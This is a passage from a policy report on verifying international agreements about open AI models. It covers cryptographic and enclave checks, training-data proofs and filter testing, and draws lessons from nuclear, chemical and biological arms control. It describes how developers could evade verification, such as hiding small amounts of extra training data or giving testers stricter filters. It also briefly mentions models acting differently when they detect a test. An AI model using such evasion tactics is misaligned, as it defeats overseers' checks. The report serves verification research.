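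| Solberg (proof) | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the time of running the model | Leaks information about the weights |
| FlashProve (proof) | 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Checks one token by default |
| Trask and colleagues (enclave) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5 percent extra | Google checked its own attestation |

Proofs can take less computation if the verifier accepts some risk of missing a fraud. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a spot check of one path through the network, which takes milliseconds. For a test with hundreds of questions, repeated spot checks might deter a developer that fears getting caught.

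### Whether dangerous data was left out

To show that it removed dangerous material, a developer would have to open its training data to inspectors, who could then search it. That data may be the developer's most valuable secret and may contain text it had no right to copy. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes researchers searching the training data of Apertus, a Swiss open model, for chemical weapons agents from a list.

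A search of training data finds names much more easily than ideas. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of public training data for the model OLMo 2 and could detect only word-for-word matches of at least 40 words. A developer could get a dangerous manual past such a search by having another AI model paraphrase it.

The inspectors would also need to know that the developer had shown them the data it actually used to train the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls evidence of this a proof of training data. In its scheme, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For an open model, the last checkpoint should match the published weights.

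**A fixed order.** Before training, the developer calculates a number from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Here H is a hash function, the *d*'s are the documents and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. The value of *s* determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents in training. Changing one character in one document changes *s*, and therefore both the weights and the order. This makes it very hard to invent a cleaner dataset afterwards that would have produced the same model.

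**Traces of memory.** A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. The verifier measures this as

M(*d*, W) = average error on unseen text − error on document *d*

where W stands for the weights at a checkpoint. If the developer really used the document when it says it did, M should jump at the next checkpoint. Testing a 1 percent sample of the data this way costs about 1.3 percent as much as the original training.

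**Repeated training.** The verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether it arrives at nearly the same weights.

In experiments on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, these tools caught several known ways of faking a training record. They are much weaker against a developer that declares its real data but also trains on something extra. The verifier can't use the memory test to find the extra text without knowing what to look for. Repeating part of the training exposes the extra text only if the verifier picks a part where it was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data added in a few places would escape detection.

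A cheating developer may need to add only a small amount of data. The smallest addition tested made up 5 percent of one of 18 stretches of training, or about 0.3 percent of the whole run. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens of biology text, equal to less than 0.06 percent of the model's training data. If a developer hid that much text in one of 18 stretches, a verifier that repeated two of them at random would have an 11 percent chance of picking the right one and would have to pay for about a ninth of the training run.

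Choi and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, whose data doesn't exist before training begins. It also requires the developer to hand over everything. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a secure, isolated cluster that both sides trust.

A full cryptographic proof of training would avoid the handover but is still impractical. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about half a year to prove. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, still listed proof of training as a research priority in January 2026.

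Rival governments can test a pledge about what the finished model can do, but a pledge to filter its training data is hard to verify. The filtering pledge might still be a useful supplement, because a whistleblower could expose a breach.

### Whether filters protect the hosted service

A foreign government can open accounts with a hosted service, send it harmful requests and see which ones it answers. With a closed model, this reveals little about the source of a refusal, and outside tests can't show which model is answering, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes. When the model is open, the government can send the same requests to its own copy of the weights and compare the results. If that copy answers 60 of 200 requests and the hosted service answers 10, something on the company's servers is blocking most of the requests the model would otherwise answer.

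Something other than a filter might explain how often a service's model refuses. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers can't verify a service's hidden prompt or the precision at which it runs the model, and either could change the refusal rate. The cause may not matter much for a pledge about misuse, as long as the protection is there every day and for every user.

A dishonest company would try to make sure its filters are working whenever testers check. It could recognise the testers' accounts or internet addresses and apply stricter filters to them. It could also filter requests from abroad but not from home, or filter its website but not its paid service for programmers. The verifier therefore needs ordinary-looking accounts spread across regions and products, and it should test at unpredictable times. If a company switched its filters off on 10 percent of days, tests on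 30 randomly chosen days would have a 96 percent chance of catching it at least once. The company may block the verifier's accounts for breaking its rules, which would at least show that its monitoring works.

Attestation could help here too. Schnabl and colleagues designed their enclave so that each reply can carry a signed statement that it came from the model that passed the audit. A company could run its filter in the same enclave and have the statement cover both. But such statements protect only users who check them, and someone planning a cyberattack would willingly use an unfiltered service without them. The verifier would therefore have to know that the company had no other way to access the model, and to show that, the company would have to account for all the computers that run it.

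Checking the filters on a developer's servers may not be worthwhile when the weights are public, because anyone the filters block can download the model instead. Checking filters matters more for models that a company offers only as a service.

### Whether stronger models stay withheld and secure

Companies sometimes withhold a model because they think it is dangerous. *AViD Workshop 2026*, which describes a meeting on verifying AI development, mentions that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public early in 2026 because of its potential for misuse. A rival government can easily see that a company hasn't published a model, but not who is using it in private, whether the company's own government has a version without safeguards, or whether someone has stolen a copy.

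These are mostly negative claims. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the unequal burden of proof for such claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. An inspector can examine every model that a company declares and still not know whether an undeclared one exists.

One way to narrow the gap is to make the company register its models early. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers deposit cryptographic commitments to all their checkpoints and training data with at least one independent body, and that no model go into use without approval, even inside the company. The commitments reveal nothing by themselves, but if a model later leaked or caused an incident, inspectors could use them to check whether the company had registered it. Failing to register a model would be a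 breach regardless of the model's capabilities.

To find a model that the company never registered, a verifier would have to look for the computers that trained it. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would tap the connections between AI chips or measure their power use. The verifier would add up the work that the company declares and check whether any chip time is unaccounted for. The inspected state would have to open its largest data centres and show that it has no others.

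Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published design principles for using enclaves to protect a model's weights. Attestation could show that a data centre decrypts the weights only inside approved hardware. It could not show that no other copy exists, and a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a portable hard drive.

The inspected state would also have a good reason to refuse a closer inspection, because an inspector who studies a model's defences learns how to break them, and the company may fear theft by the rival's intelligence service most of all. The state could instead let a third party it trusts attack the defences and report only whether it got in. The rival would then have to trust that third party too, and the result might be out of date within months.

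### What three broad reports expect

Three reports examine how governments could verify agreements on AI in general. One is by Baker and colleagues, who are mainly from the research organisation RAND and the auditing institute AVERI. Harack and colleagues wrote another for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the earliest.

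| Report | Usable soonest | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, whistleblower programmes, interviews | Most technical methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Security features in chips, network taps, power sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources and, with limits, to share knowledge | Rules on what data centres compute, possible within a few years of serious effort |

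According to all three, technology for checking computations is not yet ready for use between rivals but could become ready. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage of AVERI contributed to both the Oxford report and the paper by Baker and colleagues.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective ways for a government to get information. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, because small conspiracies are hard to expose. The more cautious view seems right for finding out whether a company hid a bad test result, since so few people need to know about it.

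They also disagree about intelligence work. Baker and colleagues count it among six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues think methods that don't need the other state's cooperation are of limited use for rules about computations, because one state can't reliably see what another is computing. They would rather build a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, and run the sensitive checks there. Scher and Thiergart rely more on access, arguing that on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology.

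Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that simple versions of enclave testing would probably be available soon, but that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The Google pilot bears out the first prediction, but nobody has shown that the chips could withstand such an attack.

The reports mostly concern large-scale computing, which limits their use for open models. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training a powerful model in secret. But a single processor could finish the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning attack in under nine hours. Even a complete system for monitoring data centres would miss a developer, or anyone else, who altered a finished model with so little computing power.

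## What arms control shows about checking a rival

Governments have spent decades checking whether their rivals keep promises about weapons, usually with incomplete evidence. The closest comparisons for open models are the rules on nuclear tests, civilian nuclear material, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Instruments can detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody routinely inspects the laboratories that could make a biological weapon.

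| Rules | What they restrict | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | Each country checks the other | In force since 1990 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | An international organisation in Vienna | Not in force |
| Nuclear safeguards | Diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | In force in most countries |
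| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | An international organisation in The Hague | In force since 1997 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody | In force since 1975 |

### Measuring Soviet explosions from abroad

Foreign seismic stations easily detected any Soviet test near the 150-kiloton limit, which is about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Telling 150 kilotons from 200 was much harder. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that analysts first measured the magnitude of the seismic waves and then converted it into a yield, the energy of the explosion, with a formula of this form:

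M = A + B log *q* + bias correction

M is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants based on explosions of known size. The United States had worked out its constants mainly from its tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. Waves from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lose less energy, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal American one. American experts had known of this problem since the mid-1960s. For an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

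In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If the geology made every Soviet explosion look twice as large as it was, half the correction on a logarithmic scale would leave the estimates √2 times too high, and a legal 150-kiloton test would measure about 212 kilotons on average. More measurements would narrow the uncertainty around that figure without correcting it.

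From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the test ban treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* defended the charge, arguing that the Carter administration, to avoid confronting Moscow, had introduced a correction that made tests of around 300 kilotons appear to comply.

The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union kept to the limit. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the correction, every Soviet test was within the scatter expected if none exceeded 150 kilotons. About as many American tests appeared to break the limit when measured the same way. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded a suitable type of wave from four of them, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within about 30 percent. Four tests are not many,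 the Soviet Union supplied the yields, and Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a test ban, but these results agree with the statistical evidence.

Measurements also have random errors, but a cheater can't choose which way they go. American officials described these errors as room to cheat. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. At that uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test would have a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. A 200-kiloton test would measure that low about 21 percent of the time, and the chance of five such tests all doing so would be less than 1 in 2,000.

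In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency came close to treating uncertainty as evidence of guilt. When asked why the United States considered Soviet violations likely, he told Congress that it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

Tests of open models can go wrong in similar ways. Sending more harmful requests reduces random error, but it won't correct a biased grader or a fault in how the tester runs the model. A government that suspects that a rival's model breaks a limit should run the same test on its own country's open models. If those models seem to break the limit as often, the test may be faulty.

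Even with perfect measurement, the limit would have done little. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The Americans then raised their offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Both countries could also test larger warheads for almost two years before the limit took effect. Baker and colleagues warn of the same problem in AI, where a state could prove it had followed a technical rule without showing that the rule reduced the danger. Governments could, for example, agree on a limit just above what their developers' next models can do.

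### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 each of the two governments let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its own test site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project as an attempt to settle the verification dispute that was holding up ratification of the 1974 treaty. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

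The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests*.

Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic measurements gave 140. CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, so its readings were consistent with a legal test. The State Department said the test had complied, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. The United States had been much less forgiving of high readings from Soviet tests.

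The experiment gave each side information it had lacked for years. An American participant told the Los Angeles Times that the team had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). The 1974 treaty had provided for an exchange of such data on ratification, but the United States prolonged the uncertainty it was complaining about by not ratifying the treaty until 1990.

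Calibration made cheating much harder to hide. With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, a 200-kiloton test would measure 150 or less under 2 percent of the time, instead of 21 percent. Combining independent methods also helps. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5. The gain disappears if all three methods share the same bias, as it does with independent checks of a model.

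Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which rivals worked together on verification and made later arms control easier. For AI, the equivalent of an explosion of known size would be a reference model with a known weakness. One government could train a harmless open model to refuse requests on some subjects and answer those on others, then see whether both sides' tests found the pattern. This would be a cheap addition to joint model testing, whereas the Nevada explosion cost $25 million.

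A government can also use its choice of verification method to avoid an agreement. CORRTEX requires the host's cooperation and can't find a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that colleagues opposed to a full test ban saw these limitations as virtues, because time spent on the method delayed a ban. A government that wanted no limits on open models could likewise demand perfect cryptographic proofs before discussing tests that anyone can already run on public weights.

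### Explosions too small to identify

The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so its monitors have to find very small ones. By February 2026, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, had 307 of its 337 planned monitoring facilities operating (CTBTO, 2026). These facilities can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly one three-hundredth of the old limit.

That month the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that an American official also accused China of hiding its tests by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In rock, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne test might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. China called the accusation completely groundless and said the United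 States was looking for an excuse to resume testing.

The public evidence can't settle the dispute. In its first statement, quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), the CTBTO said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Eleven days later it added that its stations had recorded two events, 12 seconds apart, that were too small for it to determine their cause from those data alone. Norway's seismology foundation, NORSAR, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

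The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which could help, but only once it is in force. That requires 44 named states to ratify it, and in February nine had not. Tonga has since ratified it (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*), but Tonga is not one of the 44, so the number still missing did not change. The United States, Russia and China are among the holdouts (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

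On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an imitation of a muffled nuclear test. Password-locked models give AI testers similar practice at finding a hidden ability.

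A company can test or misuse a model privately without producing any signal that a foreign instrument could record. Open models are easy to check only after the developer publishes them.

### Counting plutonium

IAEA inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. The agency's goals specify how much diverted material inspectors should be able to detect, and how quickly. For plutonium, the amount is a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, roughly the point at which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. Critics consider this figure too high because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms.

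The IAEA's detection time is the longest it should take the agency to notice that nuclear material is missing. According to the agency's glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components if it had prepared everything else. But the agency estimates that plutonium metal can be converted in about seven to ten days, while its detection goal for unirradiated plutonium is one month.

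Measurement errors can also hide a diversion. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its accounts have a 1 percent error, that error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras.

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected its declared material. Inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. They did better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define such a refusal as a breach, so that the verifier doesn't have to prove what the state was hiding.

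For open models, only a test before release could meet the IAEA's detection-time rule. The nearest equivalent to converting plutonium is removing a model's safeguards or restoring its missing knowledge, which took one processor under nine hours for the model in *Deep Ignorance*. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2 a month after the weights came out.

Model weights have no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Two copies of a model are no more capable than one, and anyone who has one copy can make any number of others. A limit would have to apply to a model's worst-case capability, and the first public copy of a model above that limit would be a breach.

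An IAEA for AI would also need to cover the United States and China much better than the IAEA does. Inspectors check only selected facilities in those two countries and the three other recognised nuclear powers, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A close copy of this system would let the two leading AI powers choose which models outsiders could inspect.

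### Chemical inspections that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare any chemical weapons they hold and certain industrial chemicals above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations through routine inspections. In July 2023 it confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

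Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The penalty was small for a government fighting for survival. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

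The treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site anywhere in another member's territory. The organisation's executive council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member has requested one, even though the United States has openly accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme.

A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The inspected state may cover equipment and documents unrelated to the treaty, and it may keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Moving a chemical plant in that time would be difficult, but a company could delete a secretly fine-tuned model in minutes.

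Routine inspections are easier to accept than challenge inspections because they don't imply an accusation. Governments could likewise test every open model released above an agreed level of ability. They could keep challenge inspections for disputes about what happens inside a company, but should not assume that anyone would request them.

The treaty's members can also add to its list of dangers without renegotiating everything. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, they agreed in 2019 to add that family of chemicals to the strictest list. Governments could add new attack classes to a treaty on open models in the same way, and could apply them only to models released afterward.

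### Why biology resists inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Members are also supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many don't.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme to Britain, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The convention had no inspection system, and intelligence services had failed to grasp the programme's size.

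Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that provided for declarations and laboratory visits. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. In 2022 members set up a new working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its topics.

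The American objections had some merit, because permitted and forbidden work can look the same. A vaccine factory uses equipment that could also grow a weapon, and a defensive laboratory may need the dangerous organism itself. Inspectors learn little from the amount a laboratory holds, since a small sample can grow into a large one within days. The treaty allows the work if its purpose is peaceful, so inspectors often have to judge intent.

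Work inside an AI company is often just as ambiguous. A safety team that removes a model's refusals to measure its worst-case capability may produce the same files as an attacker who removes them to use that capability. Inspectors could establish that an altered model exists and who had access to it, but not reliably why someone made it. Defectors and whistleblowers could supply some evidence of the purpose, as they did for the Soviet programme.

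### How far the comparisons go

Other countries can observe the public release of a model without permission, just as they can a large nuclear test. The release gives them better evidence. Seismologists had to infer the size of a Soviet bomb from waves that had crossed a continent, and few arms inspectors have been able to take a rival's weapon away to study, but a verifier can download the model and test it repeatedly.

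The verifier learns at once that a model is public, but it still has to show that the model's safeguards or abilities break the agreed limit. It may also have to show who published the model. Seismic waves point to the country where a bomb exploded, but weights published anonymously could come from the developer, a thief or a state that wants to blame one of them. A treaty could avoid part of this dispute by making developers responsible for securing their unreleased weights, so that a leak would also be a breach.

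Missiles are a poor comparison for open models once a breach has occurred. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each sent inspectors to watch, and they could check how many missiles remained. Nobody can count the copies of an open model or confirm that the last one is gone. A state can return to compliance by destroying an illegal missile, but deleting an unsafe model from the developer's own page leaves every downloaded copy in place.

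Dong gives other reasons why arms control offers only limited guidance. AI models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and the models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong concludes that verification has to be continuous and jointly designed, on the assumption that states will try to evade it. Frequent updates are less of a problem for open models because each published version stays the same, but the verifier has to start again with every new one.

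### The inspection game

Detection matters partly because it may discourage cheating. Game theorists study this with a simple model called an inspection game. Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating if nobody catches it and loses L overall if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected result is

(1 − *p*) · *g* − *p* · L

Give compliance a value of zero. Cheating then has a negative expected value when

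*p* > *g* / (*g* + L)

With *g* = 1 and L = 4, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. The required chance rises to 50 percent with L = 1 and to just over 99 percent with L = 0.01. At L = 0.01, the state expects so little punishment that a verifier that notices every unsafe release and proves the breach 99 times out of 100 would fail to deter it.

L is likely to be small for open models because the cheater keeps what it gained. A state that has to give up a hidden missile loses the benefit of having built it. A developer caught publishing an unsafe model has already attracted users and publicity, and the copies keep circulating. Let F be the penalty. If the cheater loses its gain when caught, L = F. If it keeps the gain, L = F − *g*, and the condition becomes

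*p* > *g* / F

With *g* = 1, this makes a large difference when the penalty is modest:

| Penalty F | Detection needed if the cheater loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 45% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 56% | No detection rate is enough |

In the last row, a state would come out ahead by releasing the model even if it were certain to be caught, so better tests cannot remove the incentive to release it.

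False accusations weaken deterrence as well. If a compliant state pays the same penalty with probability *f*, compliance is worth −*f* · F instead of zero. A state that keeps its gain is then deterred only when

*p* − *f* > *g* / F

If a check catches 90 percent of breaches but also flags 10 percent of compliant models, a breach raises the chance of being flagged by 80 percentage points, so the penalty must be more than 1.25 times the gain from breaching to deter it. If the check flagged 60 percent of compliant models, the penalty would have to be more than 3.3 times the gain, because a state has little reason to comply if it expects to be accused anyway.

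Among other things, the game leaves out that neither side knows the other's gains exactly and that a state is not a single decision-maker. A company may profit from a breach that harms its government diplomatically. The government would then need to make the company bear some of that harm.

### Raising the cost of a breach

The simplest response is to publish the evidence. A developer may lose some business customers as a result, but an accusation alone is a weak penalty. For most of a decade, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit, and both countries went on testing and observing the treaty. China continues to deny the 2026 accusation, and the available evidence gives third countries no firm basis for punishing it.

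Governments could stop buying the developer's products and press cloud companies and sharing platforms to drop them. This would reduce the developer's income and make the model less convenient to use, but it wouldn't affect private copies. It could hurt future sales more than current ones. A loss of 0.2 a year adds up to 2 over ten years, which would change the necessary detection rate in the table from "never enough" to 50 percent.

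Restrictions on advanced chips would be a harsher penalty, but the United States already imposes them on China, so it can't deter a breach by threatening them. It would have to relax some controls in return for compliance and restore them after a breach, which many American officials would oppose for reasons unrelated to open models.

If a rival released an unsafe open model, responding in kind would make little sense. Criminals everywhere would then have two unsafe models, and the responding government's own citizens would be among their targets. A country that suspects a rival of secret nuclear tests, by contrast, can threaten to resume its own, as the United States did in October 2025.

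Delaying the developer's next model is more promising. After a confirmed breach, the home government could require the developer to give outside testers its next model 90 days before release. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind the closed ones, so such a delay could nearly double the lag. The testing would also happen while the developer could still withhold the weights. The rival could see whether the model came out early, but would depend on the home government to punish the developer if it did.

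A developer could also deposit money with a neutral party before each release and lose it if agreed testers confirmed a breach. This would avoid a dispute over whether to impose a penalty. The deposit would have to exceed what the developer expected to gain from a breach, which might be a lot for a leading model. It would also do nothing about harm already done.

Agreeing on the response beforehand matters because governments may no longer want to punish a breach once a model has been released. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and they won't bring back the weights. A rival that expects this reluctance will take the threat less seriously. But an automatic response could punish an honest mistake. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. An agreement on open models could similarly require only corrective work after a small first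 breach and impose heavier penalties for a large or repeated one.

Governments can also reduce the gain from cheating by making it easier to comply. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues describe, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. This benefited the United States too, because an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered both countries. Sharing tools for filtering dangerous biology out of training data could work similarly. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, so a developer that received a good filter would save little by not using it.
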